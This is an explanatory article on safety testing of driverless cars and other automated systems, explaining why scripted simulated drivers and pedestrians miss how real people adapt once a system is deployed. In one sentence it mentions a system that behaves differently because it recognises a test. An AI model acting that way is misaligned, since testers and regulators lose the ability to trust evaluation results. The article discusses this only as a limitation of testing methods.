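# Safety tests with scripted agents, and what happens when the other agents adapt

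## What a safety test with scripted counterparts assumes

Companies that build automated systems usually test them in simulation before releasing them among people. A driverless car drives through simulated traffic, and a customer-service agent built on a language model (software trained to produce text) talks with another language model that plays the customer. In most of these tests, the testers decide beforehand how the simulated people will behave. Real people decide for themselves and learn about the system as they encounter it, so a safety figure from the test may no longer hold after some weeks.

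Suppose an automated vehicle (AV), or driverless car, goes through a million simulated encounters at a junction. In 1% of them, the simulated driver pushes in front although the AV has priority. The AV always gives way when this happens, but one time in a thousand it stops too late, which causes 10 collisions in total. The maker's limit is 20 per million encounters, so the AV passes. The maker then puts a fleet on the road, and local drivers learn that these cars always give way. A year later, the software is unchanged, but drivers push in at 20% of encounters. If the AV still stops too late one time in a thousand when a driver pushes in, there are now 200 collisions per million encounters, ten times the limit.

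More simulation would not have helped. Ten collisions put the rate against those simulated drivers between about 5 and 18 per million encounters (a 95% confidence interval). A billion more encounters would narrow that range to almost nothing, but the rate stopped being relevant once drivers adapted.

The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is plausible. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports on a driver who has noticed that Waymo's driverless taxis wait longer at stop signs and says, "even if it's not my right of way, I'll still go first." This is one person's anecdote from TikTok. Other people in the article think the cars have become pushier, which would be a change in the system rather than in the drivers.

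### Policies and simulated encounters

The *system under test* is the vehicle, program or AI agent whose safety is being evaluated. It follows a *policy*, a rule that turns what the system has observed into an action. A car's policy takes in positions and speeds and returns steering and acceleration. Programmers can write a policy by hand, fit one to recordings of human drivers, or obtain one through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. In the driving example in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), the reward depends on the autonomous vehicle's speed and its distance from the human's car, with weights that set how much each one matters.

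Many methods for training driving programs treat other road users as part of the environment, with behaviour that is fixed or comes from a separate model, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). The assumption that other drivers don't adapt can therefore enter during training, well before the safety test. A program that practises among drivers who never learn loses only time when it gives way. It can't learn from this training that giving way repeatedly might lead more people to push in.

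A simulated encounter runs in small steps. In *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the AV's policy picks the AV's next position and speed at each step, using the map and everything that has happened so far. The simulator then moves everyone else based on the same history. This is called *closed-loop simulation* because the AV's actions change what happens next. If the AV brakes, the car behind it may brake too, and the AV then has to respond to that. When the driving software is fed a recorded video instead, its actions don't change what the video shows next.

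### Scripted, reactive and adaptive counterparts

A *counterpart* is any other person or agent whose actions affect the outcome for the system under test, such as a driver at a junction, a pedestrian, a customer, or another company's software agent. A *scripted counterpart* is simulated, and the testers fix its actions, or its rule for choosing them, before the test.

The simplest script is a fixed movement. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a car cuts into the AV's lane at constant speed. Once the car starts to move sideways, it does not respond to the AV, and the gap and speed difference at that moment determine everything it does. In log replay, recorded cars also repeat their movements whatever the AV does.

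A *reactive counterpart* responds to the system within an encounter, but it is still scripted because it follows a fixed rule set by the testers. One example is a simulated car that slows when the AV slows. A formula such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the car ahead, is enough to produce this behavior. An *adaptive counterpart* changes its rule between encounters because of what it has learned about the system.

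People who call a simulator "interactive" usually mean that its traffic reacts. Such traffic can brake, swerve and yield convincingly and still treat the AV the same way on the millionth encounter as on the first. *ReactSim-Bench*, for example, tests whether simulated drivers respond sensibly when an AV departs from the recorded route. Each of its 2,636 scenarios consists of one second of history and eight seconds of simulated driving, which is long enough to see whether a car brakes. But the simulated drivers respond only to the map and to events within that scenario, so they can't learn from one scenario to the next.

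Sagheb and colleagues make the same distinction for real people. When an AV merges in front of a human driver, the human slows down, and most earlier research on robots that influence people assumed that the human would slow down every time. After several merges, though, the driver may speed up to pass the AV or keep it from merging. The robot's action affects both the human's immediate response and the strategy the human uses in the next interaction.

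A counterpart can be scripted even if it was built with machine learning or behaves aggressively. Developers can train a simulated driver on millions of hours of traffic, but if they freeze it before the test, it is scripted. In another part of the Michigan framework, the simulator picks out the car most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous moves far more frequent. That car is aggressive, but it is still scripted because it doesn't learn about the AV from one episode to the next.

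### The claim in symbols

Write $p$ for the policy of the system under test and $s$ for a population of counterparts, meaning which rules they follow, how common each rule is, and in what situations the system meets them. Then $R(p, s)$ is the rate of harm when a system with policy $p$ meets population $s$:

$$R(p, s) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim s}\big[\Pr(\text{harm} \mid p, c)\big]$$

Here $c$ is one counterpart in one situation, drawn from $s$, and the expression is the average chance of harm over all such draws. In the junction example, it is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 per million. A *safety claim* is a statement that harm occurs at or below a given rate under stated conditions. The test supports a claim about $R(p, s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the test population, but the risk to people on the road is $R(p, s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the real population at time $t$ after release.

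Liu and colleagues define their crash rate as an average over a distribution of traffic. They calculate the probability of an episode by multiplying the probability of its starting situation by the probability of each later action the surrounding cars take, given the traffic situation at that moment. None of these probabilities depends on earlier episodes, so the simulated cars are scripted in that sense, even though they react to the AV at every step.

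The population $s_t$ depends on $p$ as well as on time. Performative prediction, the study of models whose release changes the data they then meet, provides a theory for this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) defines $\text{Risk}(\theta, Q)$ as the expected loss of a model $\theta$ on data distribution $Q$, so it takes the same two kinds of argument as $R(p, s)$. Once people start to use the model, it produces a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. The loss that matters is therefore $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$, which can be much higher than the loss on the original data.

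The simplest version of the theory has no memory: the world answers each model as if no other had come before it. That is too simple for drivers, who learn over months. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next population depend on the present one too, which in the notation used here gives

$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, p)$$

for some transition rule $T$ that the maker doesn't know. One of their examples has several groups that hear about a new model at different speeds. For an AV, these might be commuters who meet the fleet every morning and visitors who meet it twice a year. The population then goes on shifting although the model stays the same. It may settle down, if the effect of earlier states fades fast enough, but it may also swing back and forth between two states. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) goes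 further and lets the data depend on the whole history of released models in any way at all. All of this is theory about predictive models such as credit scores, so it supplies a structure for thinking about traffic and no numbers. Still, it gives a reason to distrust one common inference, namely that a system whose software hasn't changed for a year must be facing the same world as a year ago.

### Two separate gaps

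Let $h$ be the real population on the day of release. The difference between the rate after release and the rate in the test then splits into two parts:

$$R(p, s_t) - R(p, s_0) = \big[R(p, h) - R(p, s_0)\big] + \big[R(p, s_t) - R(p, h)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error from misdescribing people as they are now. The second is the effect of later changes, including whatever people learn about $p$.

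The first gap is part of what engineers call the reality gap, the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) collected 235 studies on it. A simulation that is easier than real driving gives engineers false confidence, while one that is harder leads them to spend time on failures that would never happen on the road.

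With enough work, testers can make this gap look small. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, compared the crash rate of their simulated human traffic with Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. The simulation gave 2.93 crashes per million miles and the records 3.00. The fit is close but somewhat less impressive than it looks, because their method tunes the frequency of simulated human errors towards real crash statistics. The records also show how people drive around other people. People may treat a driverless car differently even on the first day, which would also be part of the first gap.

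Even if the simulated traffic fit the records perfectly, the second gap would remain. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system that crashed about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Subtle effects hardly matter for a system that crashes so often, but two of its habits illustrate the gap. In 81% of the test cases, it over-reacted to a car cutting in, and in 71% of the crosswalk cases, it waited several seconds after the pedestrian had crossed. People who regularly used the same road would notice these habits within days, but the simulated traffic can only respond to each long wait as it happens and can't learn to expect the next one.

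The second bracket can be negative. For example, drivers who know that an AV brakes hard may follow it at a greater distance. *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) calls it highly likely that drivers will adapt to AVs, but adds that there are opposing hypotheses about how. The two brackets can also cancel. If the simulated drivers were more aggressive than real ones, and the real ones then became more aggressive, the crash count after a year could match the test almost perfectly even though both brackets were far from zero. Not everything in the second bracket comes from $p$, since traffic also changes with new speed limits, new phones and other companies' AVs.

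### Adapting without malice

People who change their behaviour around a system don't necessarily want to harm it. The driver in Austin wants to save time. A pedestrian who steps out in front of AVs more readily than in front of human drivers may have concluded that an AV is less likely to hit them, and may be right. The collision rate can still rise, because people step out more often. Other people cooperate, for instance by leaving room for a car they know is slow to merge. A few do attack, for instance by blocking an AV to rob its passenger.

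Kehrenberg and colleagues give an example in which drivers make a program's recommendation wrong without trying to game it. A navigation program recommends the fastest route out of a concert, many drivers take it, and the route is no longer the fastest. They compare this with bank customers who change their payment patterns to get a better credit score. The formula $R(p, s_t)$ treats the two cases alike because it counts harms regardless of motive. But anyone who wants to predict $s_t$ or do something about it needs to distinguish them. Police and passwords may deter an attacker, but they don't help when many people have correctly noticed that a car will stop.

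A system that behaves differently because it recognises a test poses a separate problem. Its policy on the road differs from the tested policy $p$, regardless of what the counterparts do.

### Why testers use scripts anyway

Scripted counterparts are a reasonable choice despite these limits, mainly because crashes are rare. Showing on real roads that an AV's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, and a software update can create a need for fresh evidence. Road tests also expose people to the failures that testers are looking for. In simulation nobody gets hurt, and a thousand computers can simulate a thousand dangerous situations at once. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) describes simulation as often the first stage of testing, before selected cases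 are tested in the real world. It adds that developers tend to model the vehicle under test in detail and other road users in simplified form.

Regulators now also rely on such evidence. Under international rules that UN News (2026) reported in June, manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

A script also makes the test repeatable. If an AV hits a simulated cyclist, engineers can change the software and repeat the test with the cyclist behaving the same way. If the collision disappears, they know the software change prevented it. If the cyclist learned between runs, its behavior could change too, and engineers couldn't attribute the result to the software alone. *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of test facilities for automated vehicles, lists low cost and reproducible results among the strengths of simulation.

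The method that makes rare events practical to test also depends on the script. Liu and colleagues make dangerous moves more frequent, then correct for this by weighting each episode by its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the test. This technique, importance sampling, gives an unbiased estimate of the crash rate, but the testers have to know the ordinary probabilities. If drivers learned from one episode to the next, the probability of a given move would depend on what the AV had done in earlier episodes, and these weights would be wrong.

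Finally, scripts let regulators and buyers compare systems, because every system faces the same $s_0$. This advantage ends at release, because the agents around each system then adapt to that system. The AV in the junction example has 10 collisions per million encounters, and a rival that holds its priority more firmly might have 15. Both pass, and the first looks safer. If drivers learn to push in front of the first at 20% of encounters but keep treating the rival as before, the rates a year later are 200 and 15.

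## Checking what the simulated road users in a test can do

Before asking how real drivers will change, an assessor can make a simpler check of what the simulated drivers can do. Testers mostly choose among recordings, a car-following formula, a model trained on driving data, and limits written into a rule or standard. This choice can change the result a great deal. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, ran the same *planners* (the part of the driving software that chooses path and speed) through 1,000 crowded scenes with eight kinds of traffic. One planner, PDM-Closed, scored 8 out of 100 among cautious cars and 30 among cars controlled by a model of human driving. Cautious cars often blocked the road, and a run scores zero if the planner doesn't reach its goal. In the notation of the previous section, $p$ stayed the same and only $s_0$ changed.

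### Log replay

Log replay is exact only for as long as the AV drives the way the recording car drove.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how a departure from the recording affects the crash count. They rebuilt 55 recorded street scenes in a form that gives a driving program artificial camera images and laser scans. They then ran four published programs through each scene from three slightly different starts, for up to 12 seconds per run, once with replayed traffic and once with traffic that brakes for the AV.

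Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the program. Most of these were not the program's fault, because a recorded car drove into the AV. Of the collisions that were not the AV's fault, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the AV had braked hard in the preceding two seconds in only 6%. Typically the AV drives a little slower than the recording car did, and the car behind repeats its recorded motion and hits it. When the car behind could brake, episodes with a collision of this kind fell from 195 to 9, out of 656 pairs. The replay result would therefore be badly misleading as a crash rate, although the four programs ranked in the same order whether or not the car behind could brake.

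Collisions that were the AV's fault rose from 113 with replay to 139 with reactive traffic. Li and colleagues write in the abstract that replay inflates collision rates "while under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself" (the *ego* is the vehicle under test). The data support the first claim much better than the second. The rise in at-fault collisions is 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +10, and they call it not significant in the body of the paper. It appears in all four programs, so it may be real. But the reactive mode also adds up to six cars when the road around the AV empties, which gives the AV more to hit. And 36% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened after the AV had strayed so far from the recorded path that Li and colleagues no longer count the artificial images as reliable.

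Zhang and colleagues looked for scenes in which replay has to fail. The AV departs from the recording in all 2,636 scenarios of ReactSim-Bench. It changes its timing in 937, shifts sideways in 900, and heads in another direction in 799. A planner proposed the departures, and people checked that each one was drivable and that the other road users could reasonably avoid a crash. With replayed traffic, the AV collided with another road user in 83.46% of the scenarios and came within half a second of a collision in 98.14%. These results show that a recording doesn't predict what happens once the AV gets in someone's way, but they don't estimate how often replay fails in ordinary testing, because Zhang and colleagues selected the scenes for conflict.

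### The Intelligent Driver Model

The usual remedy is to let a formula control the other cars. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) sets a car's acceleration like this:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (g^*/g)^2\big), \qquad g^* = g_0 + \max\left(0,\; v\tau + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}\right)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $g$ the gap to the car ahead, $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing, and $g^*$ the desired gap. Li and colleagues set the maximum acceleration $a$ to 2 m/s², the comfortable braking rate $b$ to 3 m/s², the minimum gap $g_0$ to 2.5 m, the time gap $\tau$ to 1.2 seconds, and $\delta$ to 4.

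Suppose a car with a desired speed of 15 m/s is travelling at 10 m/s, 20 m behind another car travelling at the same speed. The desired gap is 14.5 m, which is less than the actual gap, and the car accelerates at about 0.6 m/s². If the car ahead suddenly slows to 5 m/s, the desired gap grows to 24.7 m, which is more than the actual gap, and the car behind brakes at about 1.4 m/s².

The only other vehicle in the IDM formula is the car ahead, so IDM cars cannot react to vehicles in adjacent lanes, as *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) points out. The formula doesn't steer either, so in most simulators an IDM car follows the middle of its lane. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an IDM car turning across the AV's path at a junction. The IDM car holds its line and takes the right of way every time, where a human driver might edge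 aside or wave the AV through. But an IDM car is very good at stopping for whatever is directly in front of it, because the standard formula has no reaction time and no lapses of attention.

IDM traffic also suits planners like PDM-Closed, which won the 2023 nuPlan contest. Much of the evidence here comes from nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark built on 1,282 hours of recorded driving in four cities. PDM-Closed assumes that everyone else will hold their speed for the next four seconds, uses IDM to generate 15 candidate plans with different target speeds, and executes the plan with the best score. It can't change lanes. Distelzweig and colleagues report that it scored 92 out of 100 on nuPlan's standard test set and 42 on a set of harder, handmade situations. The benchmark's scoring may also help PDM-Closed, since *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, notes that the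 metrics reward conservative driving.

Planners that learned by imitating human drivers do worse among IDM cars than in replayed traffic. According to *CaRL* (2025), Diffusion Planner, one of the best of them, scores about 90 in replayed traffic and 83 in IDM traffic, while PDM-Closed exceeds 92 in both. *CaRL* attributes the drop to training, because imitation planners learn from recordings in which other road users don't react to them, and then struggle with ones that do. That may be part of the reason, but the IDM cars' own behavior could also contribute to the drop, and nuPlan-R provides a way to check.

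### Traffic learned from recordings

A learned traffic model generates each car's next movement from the map and the last second or two of movement. SMART, a widely used example, cuts recorded driving into half-second pieces and predicts the next piece for every car, much as a language model predicts the next word. Diffusion models start from random movements and refine them step by step into plausible ones. With either kind of model, simulated cars can change lanes, squeeze past a stopped van or yield to a car coming from the side, if the recordings contain enough examples of these maneuvers.

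Peng and colleagues replaced IDM with a diffusion model and reran the same planners. They also tested the recorded human drive by having the AV repeat it exactly. The scores run from 0 to 100 and combine collisions, near-collisions, progress and comfort.

| What drives the AV | Hard set, IDM cars | Hard set, learned cars | Random set, IDM cars | Random set, learned cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 68.80 | 85.85 | 75.86 | 94.25 |
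| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 | 91.64 | 90.62 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 | 83.21 | 88.46 |

On the hard set, PDM-Closed beats Diffusion-Planner by 6 points among IDM cars but loses by 8 among learned ones. On the random set, PDM-Closed stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 8 points to 2 when learned cars replace IDM cars.

The top row is the most useful because the human's path is identical in every run, so the rise from 68.80 to 85.85 must come from the other cars. In IDM traffic, the human drive scored worse than PDM-Closed, apparently because the IDM cars didn't make the small adjustments that the real drivers had made. This means that at least some of the points Diffusion-Planner lost among IDM cars were due to how those cars behaved.

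Diffusion-Planner isn't necessarily the safer of the two, because only the cars that interact most with the AV use the learned model, and the rest replay the recording. Replayed cars favor an AV that repeats its own part in the same recording, and they may also favor, to a lesser degree, a planner that imitates human drivers. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) note in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* that some benchmarks also deduct points for leaving the human's recorded path, even when the other path is just as good. They think this partly explains the score shifts in nuPlan-R. They tested their own planner on 150 recorded scenes. On 16 safety and traffic rules that don't refer to the recording, it matched the human drive on average, though it did somewhat worse on a few, such as the speed limit. It did 10 percentage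 points worse than the human drive on two rules that do refer to the recording.

Learned traffic is also not consistently harder or easier for planners than IDM traffic. Hajieghrary and colleagues report that Hagedorn and colleagues found that tests with IDM traffic overestimate planners' performance, and that scores fall by varying amounts when learned traffic replaces it. Peng and colleagues found that most of the learned planners they tested scored higher with learned traffic. Distelzweig and colleagues found that PDM-Closed did better among SMART cars than among IDM cars in crowded scenes (30 against 24) but slightly worse in randomly chosen ones (61 against 64).

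### Realism scores and reactions

Developers usually validate a learned traffic model by measuring how closely its behavior matches recorded driving. The best-known contest for this is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a single model controls every vehicle in that contest, including the one that stands for the AV. This makes collisions much easier to avoid. If the model predicts that the AV will slow down and let another car go first, it will, because the same model is driving it.

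In a real test, the AV runs its own software and may not slow down. Zhang and colleagues measured both situations. The collision columns in this table give the average number of simulated cars that hit the AV and were at fault in each scenario.

| Traffic model | Average distance from recorded positions | Collisions when the model also drives the AV | Collisions when the AV drives independently |
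|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |

For the three most realistic models, collisions rise eleven- to fifteen-fold once the AV drives independently. Part of the rise comes from the AV's deliberately awkward behaviour, but the realism score does not predict it. MTR matches the recordings worst of all six models but has almost as few collisions as the best. It is not a good simulator in other respects, since 14% of its steering is physically infeasible. CATK, which was developed to improve on SMART, looks more realistic but reacts no better.

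Realism is a somewhat useful guide, since the three models closest to the recordings also have the three lowest collision counts. But the recordings mostly show people who weren't dealing with an emergency, so a model can copy them very accurately and still have had little exposure to an AV that stops where no human would. Zhang and colleagues also found that models generally react better when they recalculate more than once a second, because a car committed to a three-second plan can't respond to anything new until the plan runs out.

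Newer traffic models do better. Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026), in *AutoWorld*, trained one on raw laser scans as well as recorded paths, and tested it with outside planners driving the AV. The AV and the simulated cars collided at a rate of 10 to 13%, depending on the planner, compared with 35 to 38% for Nexus, the design that nuPlan-R's traffic is based on.

Yet Peng and colleagues report a collision rate of only 1.75% for Nexus, also with an outside planner and on the same recordings. The two papers evidently differ in what they count or which scenes they use, so an assessor can't compare traffic models' collision rates across papers. Even the low figure is far higher than in real traffic, where the Michigan records in the previous section show about three crashes per million miles. After a crash in learned traffic, somebody still has to work out whether the AV, the simulated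 driver or the simulator was responsible.

### Fixed assumptions in rules and standards

Regulators need something simpler than a trained model, and they tend to write down what the other road user does. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, does this for cut-ins. It assumes that a slower car moves into the AV's lane at constant speed and that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The AV must then avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of intrusion is greater than

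$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference in speed. Braking at 6 m/s² removes the speed difference while the gap shrinks by $v_{\text{rel}}^2/(2 \times 6)$ metres, and the first term is that distance divided by $v_{\text{rel}}$. The second term allows for a delay. If the AV is 10 m/s faster, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. For a closer cut-in, this clause doesn't require the AV to avoid the crash.

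This is a sensible way to decide what counts as competent driving, but the formula doesn't account for how often people cut in at 15 m or at 10 m. If drivers learn that a certain AV always brakes and begin to cut in more closely, more of the cut-ins will fall below the limit. The AV will still meet the requirement, but there will be more collisions.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, is more general. It lists what a safety model has to assume about other road users, such as how hard the car ahead might brake or how long a driver takes to respond, but whoever applies it chooses the numbers. An assessor therefore needs those numbers as well as the company's statement that it follows the standard. If the company assumes the car ahead will brake gently, its vehicles will keep too short a gap, but if it assumes the hardest possible braking, they will keep a long gap that other drivers may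 learn to take advantage of.

### What Waymo has published

Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, has described its simulated road users in several places. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) lists 47 contacts with other road users or objects over 6.1 million miles. Of these, 29 occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if a human safety driver had not taken over. Waymo used models of how human drivers avoid collisions to estimate how the other people would have reacted.

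A year later, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with the company's software, while the other vehicle kept to its reconstructed movements. This method is close to log replay, and it is reasonable for a crash that takes a couple of seconds, because a driver who ran a red light would presumably have run it no matter who was coming. The third source is the Sim Agents contest, which emphasizes resemblance to recordings.

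Waymo has used different counterparts for different purposes, which is good practice. But none of these three works describes the population of road users in the simulations that Waymo runs before it releases new software. An outside assessor would have to ask Waymo what share of the simulated drivers tailgate or push in, for example, and whether anyone revises those shares as people in Phoenix and San Francisco get used to the cars.

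### Errors in both directions

Scripted traffic can be too lenient as well as too harsh, so a system that passes is not necessarily safe with a margin to spare. Replay produces rear-end collisions that a real driver would have prevented, and a human drive that went well loses points when it is scored among IDM cars. But IDM traffic also makes a planner look better than it is, because the planner never needs to negotiate. Li and colleagues' reactive traffic is probably too lenient as well. It uses IDM for braking and never changes lanes, and they have not compared it with real driving. Its drivers notice things without delay, although its pedestrians notice them 0.6 seconds late. Some real drivers would have run into the back of those AVs, so 9 collisions in 656 episodes may be too few, just as 195 was far too many. Nobody knows whether such errors cancel out in a given test.

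All of this concerns the first of the two gaps, the error in describing how people behave now. Better models are narrowing that gap, but even the best simulated road users trained on recordings do not learn from one encounter to the next. AutoWorld, for example, takes at most two seconds of history as input. Developers can retrain the models on newer recordings, which will include whatever drivers had learned by then about the software in use, but the simulated road users still will not adapt after training.

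### Questions for an assessor

Most of these questions have short factual answers, and a developer who can't answer them probably hasn't checked.

- What can each simulated road user respond to? A car that only responds to the vehicle ahead can't be used to test merging or an unprotected turn.
- How many of the cars near the AV actually react, and how many replay a recording? In nuPlan-R only a selected few react.
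- When the developer validated the traffic model, did the AV drive independently, or did the model drive it too?
- How does a recorded human drive score in this traffic? If it scores badly, the traffic is suspect.
- Who decides which collisions count? Li and colleagues don't blame an AV that is standing still or that a faster car hits from behind. That is fair to the planner, but the passengers are in a collision either way, and a safety claim about harm has to include it.
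- Does the result survive a change of traffic? A planner that passes among IDM cars should also face learned cars, cautious cars and aggressive ones. (Traffic trained to cause failures serves a different purpose, since it looks for the worst case and not the usual one.)
- Where and when did the recordings take place, and had the people in them ever met a driverless car?
- What would a simulated driver do differently at the hundredth encounter with this AV? For every model in this section the answer is "nothing".

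## Predicting how others will respond and what that does to the safety figure

To predict what a real driver would do at the hundredth encounter with an AV, an assessor has to know what the driver wants and has come to believe about the car. The usual tool is game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It gives a plausible direction for the change in the driver's behavior but only a vague idea of its size, which is a serious weakness when the safety claim is about one-in-a-million events.

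### The crosswalk game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed crosswalks as a game of chicken. In the classic game, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but if neither swerves they crash. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian either steps out or waits, and the driver either yields or keeps going. Each would like to go first but would rather wait than collide.

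This game has two stable outcomes. If pedestrians expect cars to keep going, they wait, and drivers who expect them to wait have no reason to slow down. If pedestrians expect cars to yield, they step out, and drivers have to yield. Each outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Local custom helps decide which outcome a city ends up with. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a street in Rome where residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash. On most streets cars go first, even where the pedestrian has the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone.

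Pedestrians who know that an AV will see them and obey the law can step out with almost no risk of being hit, and the car will yield. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for city planners, Millard-Ball (2016) points out that a good way to win at chicken is to prefer death to losing, and AVs can't behave that way.

The argument holds only if the AV has enough room to brake when somebody steps out. Pedestrians must also be able to recognise AVs, or there must be so few human drivers left that it doesn't matter, as Millard-Ball concedes in TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets*. Driverless taxis with large sensors on the roof are easy to recognise, but a privately owned AV might not be, and pedestrians who are unsure may keep waiting.

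People's behaviour could also change abruptly as AVs' share of traffic grows. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game between a cyclist and a vehicle at a junction. The vehicle's payoffs are an average of those for AVs and human drivers, weighted by that share. While the share is below 14/17, or about 82%, there is an equilibrium in which the cyclist yields and the vehicle goes. Above 82%, the average vehicle would rather stop even for a cyclist who is waiting, and the only equilibrium left is for the cyclist to ride out and the vehicle to stop. The payoffs are assumptions, so the exact threshold means little, but the abrupt change is a reason not to extrapolate from a city with a few AVs to a city full of them.

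Millard-Ball describes three possible futures:

- Pedestrians take over dense neighbourhoods, and cars drop their passengers at the edge.
- Governments protect traffic with fences, fewer crosswalks and fines for jaywalking.
- Travellers find AVs so slow in cities that they keep driving themselves.

He doesn't expect any of these to prevail completely. He also told The Register (*Self-driving cars doomed to be bullied by pedestrians*, 2016) that some people will keep letting AVs through.

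Much of this is good news. Cyclists could ride in the traffic lane, parents might let their children play in residential streets, and planners could give pedestrians priority on more roads. But passengers would have slower trips. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes him as saying it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old ...".

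His prediction is about speed, though, not injuries. If the AV always stops in time, nobody gets hurt however often people step out, but a safety claim has to allow for the AV occasionally failing to stop.

### A vehicle that always yields

The crosswalk game has a single decision, but a real car and pedestrian watch each other as they approach. Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road*, therefore split the approach into turns. On each turn, both sides move either one square (slow) or two squares (fast) towards the point where their paths cross. Slowing down costs time, and a collision costs both sides a much larger amount. The value of a position follows from the values of the positions one turn later:

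$$v_{y,x} = \text{value of the game}\begin{bmatrix} v_{y-1,x-1} & v_{y-1,x-2} \\ v_{y-2,x-1} & v_{y-2,x-2} \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $y$ and $x$ are the numbers of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian still have to cover, and $v$ is the pair of results they can expect if both play as well as possible. The rows are the vehicle's two speeds and the columns are the pedestrian's. A computer finds $v$ by working backwards from the crossing point, where the results are known.

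If both sides are equally far from the point where they would collide, the best strategy for each is to slow down at random, with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, explain that the other side could predict and exploit a fixed choice. Usually one side slows on a turn when the other doesn't, and the other goes first. Occasionally neither slows in time, and this small chance of a collision gives each side its reason to yield.

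A vehicle that always yields gives pedestrians no such reason. If they all take advantage of this, the vehicle makes no progress on a busy street. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call this the "freezing robot problem" and propose restoring some deterrent, preferably one milder than a collision.

To predict how often real people yield, the model needs an estimate of how much delay a person would accept to avoid a collision. Experiments give very different estimates. When Camara and colleagues had 16 people play the game on a board, the players behaved as if they would accept almost no delay. Camara and Fox report a value of about 3 seconds for pairs of people crossing paths on foot in a laboratory, and a nearly infinite one for people who met a car in virtual reality.

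*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of the sequential game with a real AV. Twenty-seven pedestrians each crossed 20 times in front of a vehicle with a top speed of 0.2 metres per second, while an operator on board was ready to cut the motor. The model fitted their behaviour well until the last metre when it treated a collision as being as bad as a 3-second delay. Nobody would accept a real traffic accident to save 3 seconds, so this value can't be applied to real roads. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the operator to intervene, or that they were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss as well as a collision.

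The operator made three emergency stops. The pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three incidents prove very little, but they match the behaviour Millard-Ball predicts, and the experiment wasn't designed to test for it. Soni and Fox fit one collision cost to all the crossings, so their result doesn't show whether people grew bolder between the first crossing and the twentieth.

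### A worked example

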